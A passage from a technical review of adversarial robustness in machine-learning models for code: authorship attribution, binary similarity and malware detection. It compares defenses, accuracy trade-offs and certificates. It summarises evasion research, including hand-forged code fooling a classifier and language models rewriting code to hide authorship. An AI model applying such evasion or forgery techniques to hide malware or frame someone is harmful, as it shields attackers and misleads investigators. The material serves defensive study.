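Five passes is a short training run, and a longer one might do better. But the group tested the models against the same kind of imitation used in training. An attacker could query the retrained model to find changes that still work, the kind of attack RoPGen resisted least. Uhm and colleagues left adversarial training to future work, and *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) also ends with a call for defenses.

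### Checking a match by running the code

A function altered to resemble another still behaves as it did before. An analyst could therefore run both functions in a suspicious match on the same inputs and reject the match if the outputs differ. *Software Ethology* (2019) describes a system that identifies functions by their inputs and outputs instead of their code. Adding code that never runs or reordering blocks can't affect such a comparison.

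None of these studies measured how many deliberate false matches such a check would catch. The check also would not help with a function that the model had failed to match, unless the analyst ran every candidate.

Running every candidate would usually take too long. *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity* (2019) notes that comparing what code does is robust to semantics-preserving transformations but takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code. Proving that two pieces are equivalent is practical only for small ones. A sensible compromise is to run only the functions that the similarity model shortlists. The analyst still has to supply realistic inputs, because random ones, like those in Trex's micro-traces, are a poor basis for comparison.

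The likely countermove is a function that differs from the target only on rare inputs. A vulnerable function and its patched version may already be like this, because the patch changes the result only for inputs that trigger the flaw. If a share $p$ of inputs reveals the difference, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With one revealing input in a million, 10,000 tests would miss the difference 99% of the time.

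## How much accuracy does robustness cost?

How much accuracy a model loses depends on whether the coding habits a defense makes it ignore help predict the right answer. Loop style, for example, helps a model identify authors but not detect bugs. In tests on authorship models, the effect of RoPGen and normalization on accuracy in the absence of an attack ranged from a gain of 5.0 percentage points to a loss of 17.2.

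### What a model loses by ignoring a habit

Suppose Alice and Bob write equally many programs, each with one kind of loop. Alice uses `for` in 90% of hers and Bob in 30% of his. A model that sees only the loop faces these shares of all programs:

| Loop | By Alice | By Bob |
|---|---|---|
| `for` | 45% | 15% |
| `while` | 5% | 35% |

The best rule attributes programs with `for` loops to Alice and programs with `while` loops to Bob, and is right for 45% + 35% = 80% of programs. If an attacker can switch loops freely, the rule's robust accuracy is zero, because switching the loop in any correctly attributed program makes the attribution wrong. A model that treats the two loops alike has to give the same answer for every program. Its clean and robust accuracy are both 50%, so compared with the best rule it loses 30 points of clean accuracy and gains 50 points of robust accuracy.

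Wang and colleagues give the general formula. As in their theory of normalization, a component $C$ is a set of programs linked by permitted rewrites, and a fully robust model gives one answer for the whole set. The best accuracy such a model can reach is

$$Acc^* = \sum_{C} \max_{a} \sum_{x \in C} \mu(x)\,\eta(x, a)$$

where $\mu(x)$ is how often program $x$ occurs and $\eta(x,a)$ is the probability that author $a$ wrote it. (The paper's definition of $\eta$ gives the probability that the label is wrong, which must be a misprint, since the formula would then reward wrong answers.) In the example, separate loops give max(0.45, 0.15) + max(0.05, 0.35) = 0.80. Merged loops give max(0.45 + 0.05, 0.15 + 0.35) = 0.50.

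Now suppose the attacker learns one more rewrite, which joins two components. Write $s_1(a)$ and $s_2(a)$ for the inner sums, the share of all programs that author $a$ contributes to each component. Then

$$\max_a \big[s_1(a) + s_2(a)\big] \;\leq\; \max_a s_1(a) + \max_a s_2(a)$$

because one answer for both components can't beat the best answer for each. The two sides are equal only if the same author is the most likely one in both. An extra rewrite can therefore leave the best achievable robust accuracy unchanged or lower it, but never raise it.

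How much accuracy a model loses by becoming robust to a rewrite depends on what other evidence it has. Suppose Alice also puts underscores in her variable names in 80% of her programs and Bob in 20% of his, independently of their loops. The best rule that uses both habits is right 83% of the time, and the best rule that ignores loops is right 80% of the time. Ignoring loops now lowers accuracy by only 3 points, and it raises robust accuracy against loop switching from 40% to 80%. But if the model also has to ignore names, accuracy falls to 50%. The first loss was small only because the model could still use names, so a designer can't find the total loss from a long list of rewrites by testing them one at a time.

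Two programs with the same behaviour can have different likely labels in tasks other than authorship too. Wang's group gives an example from malware detection. Some harmless zip tools look like ransomware to a detector, so their developers agree to add a secret pattern to their code. A detector that learns the pattern becomes more accurate, until ransomware developers discover the pattern and add it too. A detector that ignores the pattern is less accurate only until then.

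### When normalization and adversarial training tie

A rewrite is reversible if the attacker can also undo it, such as changing a `for` loop to a `while` loop. According to Theorem 1 in the paper, ideal normalization and ideal adversarial training reach the same robust accuracy when all rewrites are reversible.

Suppose the attacker can turn any program in a component into any other. If a classifier gives two different answers there, at least one is wrong for any given program, and the attacker can always rewrite the program to get that wrong answer. The classifier therefore has no robust accuracy anywhere in the component. A normalizer replaces its answers with a single one, which loses no robust accuracy. Adversarial training can't achieve higher robust accuracy than this, however long it runs.

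"Ideal" here means exact normal forms, a classifier that can represent any rule, and a training attack that always finds the worst rewrite. Real defenses fall short of all three. In the test on 204 authors, the normalized recurrent network was 2 points more accurate on clean code than the adversarially trained one, and about twice as accurate under its worst attack. The theorem suggests that much of this gap comes from shortcuts in training rather than from a limit of adversarial training itself.

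Normalization can do worse when rewrites work in only one direction. In an example based on the paper's, Alice and Bob each write 49% of programs and Carol writes 2%. An attacker can turn Carol's program into Alice's or Bob's, but can't turn either of those into anything else. These rewrites link all three programs, so a normalizer that merges all linked programs gives them one answer and is right at most 49% of the time. A model that keeps Alice's and Bob's programs apart has a robust accuracy of 98%, because it misclassifies only Carol's.

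The revised theory avoids this by normalizing only reversible rewrites and leaving the others to adversarial training. Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the combination on a malware detector that classifies Windows programs by which of 22,761 system functions they call. A malware author can swap a call for an equivalent one, which is reversible, or add calls that the program doesn't need, but removing a call it needs would break the program. The combined detector normalized the swaps and was trained against the additions.

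| Detector | Malware missed, no attack | Malware missed, under attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial training only | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Normalization and adversarial training | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |

The combined detector raised the false alarm rate by 1.9 percentage points, but it caught nearly all the disguised malware. It also caught slightly more of the ordinary malware than the undefended detector did.

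### Measured costs for authorship

The table gives clean accuracy in percent before and after each defense. The RoPGen figures come from Li and colleagues, and the others from Wang's group.

| Defense | Model and dataset | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPGen | DL-CAIS, Code Jam C++ | 88.2 | 92.1 | +3.9 |
| RoPGen | DL-CAIS, GitHub C | 79.9 | 84.9 | +5.0 |
| RoPGen | DL-CAIS, Code Jam Java | 98.5 | 98.5 | 0 |
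| RoPGen | DL-CAIS, GitHub Java | 88.4 | 90.0 | +1.6 |
| RoPGen | PbNN, Code Jam C++ | 84.8 | 67.6 | −17.2 |
| RoPGen | PbNN, GitHub C | 76.7 | 79.7 | +3.0 |
| RoPGen | PbNN, Code Jam Java | 86.2 | 83.6 | −2.6 |
| RoPGen | PbNN, GitHub Java | 95.4 | 86.1 | −9.3 |
| Normalization | Recurrent network, Code Jam C++ | 88.4 | 78.7 | −9.7 |
| Normalization | Random forest, Code Jam C++ | 90.4 | 76.1 | −14.3 |

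The first and ninth rows come closest to a direct comparison, since both groups used the same 1,632 files and versions of the same network. RoPGen raised the network's accuracy, while normalization lowered it.

However, Li's group capped the search at three rewrites, so the attacks differed in strength. Neither group tested RoPGen against the full attack, so the gain of 3.9 points doesn't show that a model can get strong protection without losing accuracy.

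### Why some models became more accurate

The formula describes the best possible model, and a network that learns each author from seven files performs far worse than that. Wang's 2022 paper separates two kinds of accuracy loss. Distributional loss comes from merging programs with different likely authors, and no method can avoid it. Algorithmic loss comes from small samples, weak models or poor training. A defense that adds varied training examples may reduce the algorithmic loss by more than it increases the distributional loss.

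Li's group found that adding search-based attack examples to the training set raised DL-CAIS's accuracy on Code Jam C++ from 88.2% to 92.6%, slightly more than RoPGen did. The extra examples alone could therefore account for RoPGen's whole gain on that dataset. On GitHub C, the same addition gave 81.5%, compared with 84.9% for RoPGen, so something else probably helped there. The sub-networks are a plausible explanation, because researchers first used them to stop image classifiers from memorizing their training data.

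Some of the gain may also come from tuning. Li's group chose the settings that gave the RoPGen models the best accuracy and may not have tuned the undefended models as carefully.

None of this explains why PbNN lost 17.2 points on the same files where DL-CAIS gained 3.9. Li's group says only that the attribution method has a strong effect. A single rewrite may alter many of PbNN's paths through the syntax tree, so that training on imitations leaves it with fewer reliable features. A shortage of files doesn't fully explain the loss, because PbNN lost 9.3 points on GitHub Java, which has about 71 files per author, but gained 3.0 on GitHub C, which has about 31.

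### Tasks where robustness should be free

Treating a program and its rewrites as the same need not reduce accuracy if every permitted rewrite leaves the right answer unchanged. Bug detection is close to this case. When Han and colleagues applied RoPGen to CodeBERT, accuracy rose from 61.86% to 63.40% in defect detection and from 96.72% to 97.30% in clone detection. Their own defense, the majority vote over renamed copies, raised defect detection accuracy to 62.15%, although the paper's abstract reports this change as a drop of 0.29%. On four other models, the vote lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.4 points.

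The twin-network training from 2024, by a different group of Wang and colleagues, also stayed within 2.43% of the original models' accuracy.

Binary similarity models should be able to become robust without losing accuracy, because a rewrite that preserves behaviour doesn't change which functions do the same thing. Yet adversarial training badly reduced the accuracy of two of the three similarity models that Sauger's group retrained. If the theory is right, the training method caused that loss, and a better one might avoid it. Better training can't recover the accuracy that an authorship model loses by ignoring real differences between authors.

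### When a defense pays

A defense that lowers clean accuracy is worthwhile only if enough of the inputs are attacks. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that an attacker has rewritten. Let $c$ be a model's accuracy on clean code and $r$ its accuracy under attack, with subscripts $d$ for the defended model and $u$ for the undefended one. The defended model is right more often when

$$(1-p)\,c_d + p\,r_d > (1-p)\,c_u + p\,r_u$$

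Solving for $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{c_u - c_d}{(c_u - c_d) + (r_d - r_u)}$$

The break-even share is the loss on clean code divided by the sum of that loss and the gain under attack. For the normalized recurrent network, the loss is 88.4 − 78.7 = 9.7 points and the gain under the full attack is 71.5 − 0.9 = 70.6 points, so the break-even share is 9.7 / (9.7 + 70.6), or about 12%.

An attacker who knows about the normalizer would reduce accuracy more, so the next table also uses the normalized models' accuracy under the adaptive attack. For undefended models, it still uses the full attack, since that is the attacker's best option against them.

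| Model | Attacker | Loss on clean code | Gain under attack | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Doesn't adapt | 9.7 | 70.6 | 12% |
| Recurrent network | Adapts | 9.7 | 49.0 | 17% |
| Random forest | Doesn't adapt | 14.3 | 69.4 | 17% |
| Random forest | Adapts | 14.3 | 36.5 | 28% |

The last figure is the least certain. The 2022 paper reports an error bar of 13.3 points for the forest's accuracy under the adaptive attack. Varying the accuracy within that range gives a break-even share between 22% and 38%.

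If attackers have rewritten 5% of files and know about the normalizer, the undefended network is right about 84% of the time and the normalized one about 77%. If they have rewritten half, the figures are about 45% and 64%. The share of rewritten files might well be below the break-even point for a university checking coursework, but could easily be above it for an analyst who receives only malware. The share can also rise, since more people are likely to try to fool a model once they learn that it is easy.

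The same calculation gives very different results for RoPGen. For DL-CAIS, the defense never lowered clean accuracy, so it is worth using even if attacks are rare. For PbNN on Code Jam C++, it is worth using against profile-based hiding once about 30% of files are attacks, but the threshold rises to about 60% for the capped search-based attack. Both figures are rough, because Li's group tested the attacks on code by only 20 of the 204 authors.

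An analyst can also use this method to choose between two undefended models. Dipongkor and colleagues argue that larger language models gain clean accuracy by specializing in a few telling features, which also makes them easier to fool. On LeetCode programs, DeepSeek-Coder was 8 points more accurate than the smaller ContraBERT_C before any rewriting, but an estimated 3 points less accurate after one GPT-4o rewrite. ContraBERT_C would be the better choice only if attackers had rewritten at least roughly three-quarters of the files, so a lower attack success rate alone is a poor reason to prefer a model.

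### Weighing a false accusation against a missed match

The break-even share counts all mistakes equally. Li's group lists criminal prosecution and corporate litigation among the uses of authorship attribution, and in those settings a false accusation may do far more harm than a missed match. Investigators can still look for other evidence if the model names no one, but if it names Bob when Alice wrote the malware, Bob may face an investigation and the search for Alice may stop.

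A model that always has to name a candidate makes both mistakes at once, so giving them different weights doesn't change the break-even share. The weights matter when the analyst can decline to name anyone. Suppose a false accusation is $k$ times as bad as a missed match, and the analyst believes with probability $q$ that Bob is the author. Accusing him has an expected harm of $k(1-q)$, and declining has an expected harm of $q$. Accusing is better only when

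$$q > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

With $k = 9$, the analyst should be more than 90% sure.

Neither version of the recurrent network is that reliable on average, even on unmodified code. Normalization also raises the share of unmodified files attributed to the wrong author, from 11.6% to 21.3% for the recurrent network and from 9.6% to 23.9% for the random forest. An analyst could reject the least confident answers to avoid accusing more innocent people, but this would leave more files without an author. Neither group reports how confident the wrong answers were, so the number of these files is unknown. Wang's group measured only hiding attacks, so the break-even shares don't show when normalization would be worth using against someone trying to frame Bob.

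For a binary similarity model, a missed match can be worse than a false one. An analyst can check a false match by hand, but a vulnerable function that the search misses stays in the product. However, a false match is worse if it is to a trusted function and leads the analyst to skip the check.

Even a small rise in false alarms can matter when real cases are rare. The malware detector that combined normalization with adversarial training is an example. If 100 of 1,000 programs were malware, ten of them disguised by attackers, it would catch about 10.5 more malicious programs than the undefended detector and raise about 17 more false alarms, or 1.6 for each extra catch. If only ten of the 1,000 were malware, one of them disguised, it would catch about one more and raise about 19 more false alarms.

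## Can any style signal withstand a determined, well-resourced imitator?

A perfect imitation of Bob's code is code that Bob could have written, so no model can reject it without also rejecting some of Bob's real work. In practice, imitators have limited time, few samples and imperfect tools, but those limits may not protect Bob much. In one study, programmers with no training in forgery fooled a leading classifier in 70% of attempts.

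### The argument that none can

The argument has four steps:

1. Many programs do the same job, and Bob's style is his habit of choosing some of them over others.
2. An imitator controls every one of those choices.
3. If no such choice may mislead a model, the model must give the same answer for all programs that behave alike.
4. The model's answer then depends only on behaviour, so it no longer uses style.

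The first step depends on what counts as behaviour. If it means only the output for each input, the choice between a fast algorithm and a slow one is part of style. If it also includes running time, that choice is part of behaviour, and a model that ignores style could still use it. An imitator can still choose the same algorithm as Bob, though. A program's purpose can also point to an author, unless everyone is solving the same contest problem.

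The second step is true in principle, because among the programs that do what Alice needs, there is one that Bob would have written, and nothing prevents her from writing it. But she has to work out which program that is, and she has seen only some of his work.

The third step is stricter than resistance to framing requires. A model can use style and still resist framing, as long as it never attributes Alice's code to Bob. But if Alice can write exactly what Bob would have written, a model that resists framing can't attribute those programs to Bob, even when he wrote them. A model can therefore use style to detect a careless forgery, but not to prove that a file is genuine.

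Most real cases fall between a careless forgery and a perfect one. Let $a$ be the share of Bob's genuine files that a test accepts as his, and $s$ the share of forgeries that it accepts. For any test,

$$a - s \leq \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between Bob's programs and the forgeries. To find it, take every possible set of programs, compare the chance that Bob's program falls in the set with the chance that the imitator's does, and keep the largest difference.

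A perfect imitator has $\delta = 0$, so every test accepts forgeries as often as genuine files. With $\delta = 0.2$, a test that accepts 95% of Bob's files must accept at least 75% of the forgeries. More files can help the analyst, so forging one file is easier than keeping up a forged history. For $n$ independent files, the limit on $a - s$ can rise to at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$, which is 0.89 for ten files with $\delta = 0.2$.

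### What undecidability adds

Computability theory also limits the defender. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can compute, for every program, an answer that depends only on the program's behaviour, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The model in the third step therefore can't exist for a full programming language unless it always names the same person. It could exist in restricted settings, such as programs with a small number of possible inputs.

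Alice can imitate Bob without solving this problem, because she needs only one program that does what she wants and looks like his. She can get it through rewrites she knows are safe, or write it from scratch and test it.

People who want to hide from every possible model do face the problem. Horlboge and colleagues call a program $k$-anonymous if an attribution model gives its true author exactly the same confidence as at least $k-1$ others. They prove that no tool can guarantee this against every model. Suppose Alice and Bob write different programs that behave alike, and a tool anonymizes both. If the results differ, somebody could build a model that uses the difference to tell Alice from Bob. The tool must therefore give identical results whenever two programs behave alike. That would make it an exact normalizer for every behaviour-preserving rewrite, and no such normalizer can exist.

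This proof assumes the model is given the difference to look for. A real model has to learn it from samples, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that investigators can identify someone who is hiding.

In experiments by Horlboge's group, the obfuscator Tigress rewrote the code of 30 developers, but a model trained on such output still named the right author up to 24% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. The group then used an explanation method to find the remaining clues and removed them one by one until the developers were almost fully protected by the group's measure. This worked because the group could examine the attribution models, whereas someone hiding from an unknown model wouldn't know which clues to remove.

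A hiding attack can also succeed while leaving the true author high in the model's ranking. In an example from the same paper, a model gives the wrong author a confidence of 0.7, the true author 0.6, and the others 0.1. An investigator who reads the whole list would still consider the true author.

### Programmers who forged by hand

Defenders can make four replies to the impossibility argument:

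- Imitation takes effort.
- Some habits resist automatic rewriting.
- The imitator may lack samples of the victim's code.
- The choice of algorithm may carry information that a superficial rewrite leaves in place.

All four amount to saying that $\delta$ stays large in practice.

In *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno asked 28 C and C++ programmers to forge another person's code. Each participant compared two contestants' solutions to the same Code Jam problems, practised telling them apart, and then rewrote one contestant's program to look like the other's. After a first attempt without feedback, participants could test their forgeries on the 2015 random forest and keep revising, but they didn't know which features it used.

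Simko's group trained the forest on 5, 20 or 50 authors. The victims were the five contestants with the most files, about 43 each. Having that many files gave the forest an advantage. The table shows results for the final forgeries as percentages. Recall is the share of genuine files that the forest attributed to the right author.

| Authors in training | Recall on genuine files | Imitation succeeded | Hiding succeeded |
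|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 66.6 | 76.6 |
| 20 | 88.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| 50 | 84.5 | 73.3 | 86.6 |

Across the three forests, imitation succeeded 61.1% of the time before any feedback and 70.0% after it. (The percentages fit a total of 30 forgeries, although the paper counts 27.)

With 50 authors, the random forest was only about 1.15 times as likely to attribute a genuine file to its real author as to attribute a forgery to the victim (84.5 / 73.3). With five authors, the ratio was 1.5. These ratios are rough because recall covers all the authors, not just the victims. Still, an investigator who already suspected a forgery would learn little if the forest attributed the file to the suspected victim.

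The forgeries evidently took little effort. Most forgers renamed variables, copied whole lines from the victim's other programs and changed which libraries the program imported. These edits require little understanding of the program, yet 76.5% of the features in an average forgery were new or had a different value from the original. Tools can reduce the work further. *Style Counsel* (McKnight and Goldberg, 2018) describes one that uses the decision rules in a random forest to advise programmers on hiding their style or imitating someone else's.

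Authors might be better protected if an imitator had no samples of their code, but the forgers in this study could read the victim's code. The attack by Quiring's group usually succeeded even without outside samples, but it could query a model trained on the victim's files. An imitator with neither samples nor access to such a model would know much less about the victim's style. This could protect someone whose code is private, but not a developer who has published years of work.

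### Is the choice of algorithm a safer signal?

Simko's group suggests that future models use features that reflect deeper design decisions, which the forgers in their study mostly left alone. Very few forgers changed the algorithm, for example, but they didn't need to, because local edits were enough to fool the random forest. The study therefore doesn't show that such features would resist imitation by someone who knew about them.

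The choice of algorithm may also reveal little about who wrote a program. Simko's group cites Hayes and Offutt, who found that high-level features such as testability and code coverage didn't distinguish the five programmers they studied. If a problem has three sensible algorithms, the choice carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of information. Picking one author out of 204 takes $\log_2 204 \approx 7.7$ bits, so an analyst would need at least five such choices, even if every programmer's choices were perfectly consistent and distinctive.

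Compiled code gives better evidence that some stylistic habits go beyond surface features. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan et al.) found that programs still carry enough style to identify their authors after compilation and optimization. Compilation removes layout and variable names, so at least part of this signal must come from less superficial features.

But a compiler applies the same rules to everyone's code and isn't designed to make Alice's work look like Bob's. An imitator changes the source before compiling it, so forged habits could survive compilation as well as real ones do. Someone who only wants to hide their authorship may have an easier option. According to Simko's group, Muir and Wikström lowered attribution accuracy by changing the compiler settings and linking libraries statically, which copies library code into the program.

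### Can people detect a forgery?

Simko's group also asked 21 other participants to judge 12 programs each: four by the victim, four forgeries of the victim's style, and four unmodified programs by other people. At first, participants didn't know that any were forged. They judged 92.7% of the other programs correctly, but the forgeries fooled them 56.6% of the time.

The participants then judged the same programs again, knowing that some might be forgeries. The forgeries now fooled them only 23.7% of the time, but their accuracy on the other programs fell to 76.2%. Part of the improvement came from the scoring. A person who guessed would have accepted half of the forgeries in the first round, when one of two possible answers was right, but only a third in the second, when two of the three ("forgery" and "someone else") counted as right.

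In a final test, participants saw a genuine program and a forgery that solved the same problem and had to say which was forged. They did no better than chance, so the warning in the previous test may have helped mainly by making people more suspicious.

The better analysts looked at how the author used a feature, not just whether it was present. One noticed that a program used underscores as variable names in the middle of a long loop, while the victim normally used them only in very short functions. The same program included the header for assertions but contained no assertions. A model could learn these context-dependent habits, which are easy for a hurried forger to miss, but a careful imitator could learn them too.

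### What language models change

Language models can attempt changes that RoPGen's tool has to avoid, including changes to the algorithm, which weakens the argument that some coding habits resist automatic rewriting.

Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each produce eight rewritten versions of ten Java code samples. They tested all 160 versions on a random forest that had classified 95% of unmodified files correctly. The forest predicted which project a file came from, not who wrote it, so it may have relied on a project's subject or shared conventions as well as on individual style.

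According to the raw results, 18 of GPT-3.5's 80 versions (22.5%) and 22 of GPT-4's (27.5%) evaded the forest. (The paper's summary gives 24% and 29%.) Success varied widely between samples, from none of the 16 versions of one sample to 12 of the 16 versions of another, but nine of the ten samples had at least one version that evaded the forest. An attacker who can check the result and try again would therefore have a much higher success rate than the average.

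Many of the rewritten files no longer worked. Pordanesh and Tan put 80 of them back into their projects, with these results:

| Outcome | Versions |
|---|---|
| Compiled and passed the project's tests | 46 |
| Failed to compile | 33 |
| Compiled but failed a test | 1 |
| Passed the tests and evaded the forest | 8 |

The model had often changed a class name, function name or data type, which stopped the code from compiling. This inconveniences an attacker but isn't much of a danger, because the compiler reports the error before anyone else sees the file. An undetected change in behaviour would be worse, and passing the existing tests doesn't rule one out.

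If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of producing a working disguise, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one. The differences between samples show that attempts on the same file are not independent, so some files would need far fewer attempts and others far more.

Current models write much better code than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the 10% rate probably understates what an attacker can now do. But a newer model's code may still fail. In the study by Dipongkor's group, LeetCode rejected most of GPT-4o's rewrites.

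These results are about hiding authorship, and they don't show that language models make it easier to frame someone. Pordanesh and Tan came closest to testing imitation when they gave the model an example of another style to copy. Only six of those 40 versions evaded the forest, the lowest rate of the four approaches they tried. They didn't measure whether any version passed for the work of the example's author. A rewrite might also carry traces of the language model's own style. Barkhordar and Thapa found that a simple classifier could distinguish GPT-5's code from other models' code even after normalization.

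### What a certificate can promise

A test shows how a model copes with the attacks that somebody tried. A certificate guarantees that no change below a stated size alters the model's answer:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \leq r$$

Here $d$ is a way of counting changes and $r$ is the certified radius. The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't mean the answer is right.

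The certificates for code described here use randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote of the model's answers on many randomly altered copies of a program. Two programs that differ only slightly produce mostly the same copies, so their votes can't differ much, and a small change can't overturn a large enough majority. The certificate holds only with high probability, because the analyst estimates the vote from a sample of copies.

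The majority vote by Han and colleagues comes with a certificate against renaming. Suppose a program has $h$ identifiers, and each copy keeps a random $k$ of them and hides the rest. If an attacker renames $r$ identifiers, the chance that a copy keeps at least one of those is

$$\beta = 1 - \binom{h-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

The attack leaves all other copies unchanged. Let $\underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$ be cautious lower and upper estimates of the share of copies that get the right answer. The certificate holds as long as $\underline{p} - \beta\,\overline{p} > 1/2$.

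For example, if there are ten identifiers and each copy keeps one, then $\beta = r/10$. If the model is right on all 100 copies, Han's formula gives a lower estimate of about 0.933 and an upper estimate of almost 1. With four renamed identifiers, the result is 0.933 − 0.4 = 0.533, which passes, but with five it drops to 0.433, which fails.

Han's group reports an average radius of 1.63 identifiers in defect detection, where programs averaged 6.55 identifiers, and 2.39 in clone detection, where they averaged 8.20. A certificate of this kind can never cover half the identifiers, because $\beta$ is at least $r/h$ whenever a copy keeps any identifier. Renaming could not affect a copy that kept none, but keeping none amounts to replacing every name with a placeholder, which discards the evidence in names.

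The proof also wrongly assumes that the method completely hides the chosen identifiers, when it only edits some of their characters. For example, `env` might become `enQv` in a copy. If the attacker had renamed `env` to `CPUArchState`, the same kind of edit would give a very different name, so the two copies wouldn't match as the proof requires. The guarantee therefore applies to a version that completely hides the names, and somebody would have to measure the radii again for that version. The lower attack success rates that Han's group measured don't depend on the proof.

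### Certificates for any edit

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies a malware detector against any edits to a program's bytes, up to a limit. The method, also called RS-Del, makes copies of the program by deleting each byte with probability $p$. Although it uses only deletions, the certificate also covers insertions and substitutions.

Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, a copy loses all of them, and what remains could equally have come from the original program. If a share $\mu$ of the original's copies gets the right answer, at least $\mu - 1 + p^r$ of the altered program's copies must get it too. With two possible answers and a simple majority vote, the certified radius is

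$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

The table shows results on one of the group's two collections of Windows programs.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy without attack | Median radius, in bytes | Median radius, as share of file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 0.002% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 0.026% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 0.056% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 0.227% |

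The detector still works well with 99.5% of each file removed. At that setting, its answer was correct and certified against 128 byte edits for 91% of programs. The second collection was harder, and accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% in exchange for a median certified radius of 68 bytes.

A radius of 128 bytes is useful for malware detection. When Huang's group ran hand-written detection rules on a sample of programs, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. The method also lowered the success of some attacks well beyond the certified radius.

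Huang and colleagues could also give one class more protection than the other. By changing the decision threshold, they raised the median radius for malicious programs to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy. An authorship model could in principle use the same idea to make framing harder, though this would make hiding easier, but they didn't test that.

### Why certificates don't reach a whole-file rewrite

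These radii are tiny compared with what an imitator can change. Even if the model is right on every copy, the certificate requires $p^r$ to be at least one half. For large $r$, each copy can therefore keep at most about $0.69/r$ of the file. To certify a rewrite of the whole file, $r$ has to equal the file's length, so each copy would keep an average of 0.69 bytes, which is too little for any model to recognize an author.

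Source files run into the problem much sooner than large executables. The contest programs that Quiring's group attacked averaged 74 lines, or about 2,200 characters at 30 characters per line. The setting that certifies 137 bytes would protect fewer than five of those lines and leave about 11 characters in each copy.

Better mathematics might enlarge these radii, but if a model correctly attributes Alice's and Bob's versions of a program, no valid certificate can cover the rewrite that turns one into the other. If the versions are $d$ edits apart, their certified radii must add up to less than $d$, because otherwise some program between them would have to be attributed to both people.

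Exact normalization, by contrast, can cover changes to every line of a file, but only those on its list of rewrites.

### Evidence from outside the code

The impossibility argument assumes that the imitator controls all the evidence. An imitator does control everything in a source file, but not the records that somebody else keeps.

Git, the most common system for tracking changes to code, stores each change as a commit with an author's name and a date. Whoever creates an ordinary commit can choose both, as the ForceMemo attackers did, so the name and date prove very little about who wrote the code or when.

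A signed commit is stronger evidence than style. Bob makes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with Bob's key approved the content and that nobody has altered it since. Copying Bob's style doesn't help an attacker produce that signature. But Bob can sign code that Alice or a language model wrote, so the signature shows approval rather than authorship. An unsigned commit is suspicious only if Bob normally signs his work, and few developers sign everything.

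A hosting service may also record when someone logged in to an account, and from which address and device. An unfamiliar device could reveal an intruder. But such records fail in one of the scenarios that motivated Simko's group, in which an attacker obtains an established contributor's credentials and submits malicious code in that person's style. The account and the style then both point to the victim.

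The typing patterns and edit sequences that Horváth and colleagues describe help only if someone recorded them. Even then, an imitator could write the code elsewhere and type it in.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | Someone with Bob's key approved this exact content | That Bob wrote it, or that nobody had stolen the key |
| Account records | Bob's account submitted the code at a certain time, from a certain address | That Bob was using the account |
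| Editing history | The code developed step by step on a certain machine | Who was typing, or who composed the code |

These records help little with malware found on a victim's computer if its author never signed it or uploaded it through a known account. They are most useful to projects that can require signatures and keep logs before an attack.

Records and style can also fail together. Bob's laptop may hold his signing key, a logged-in account and years of his code, so a thief who can unlock it has everything needed to imitate him.
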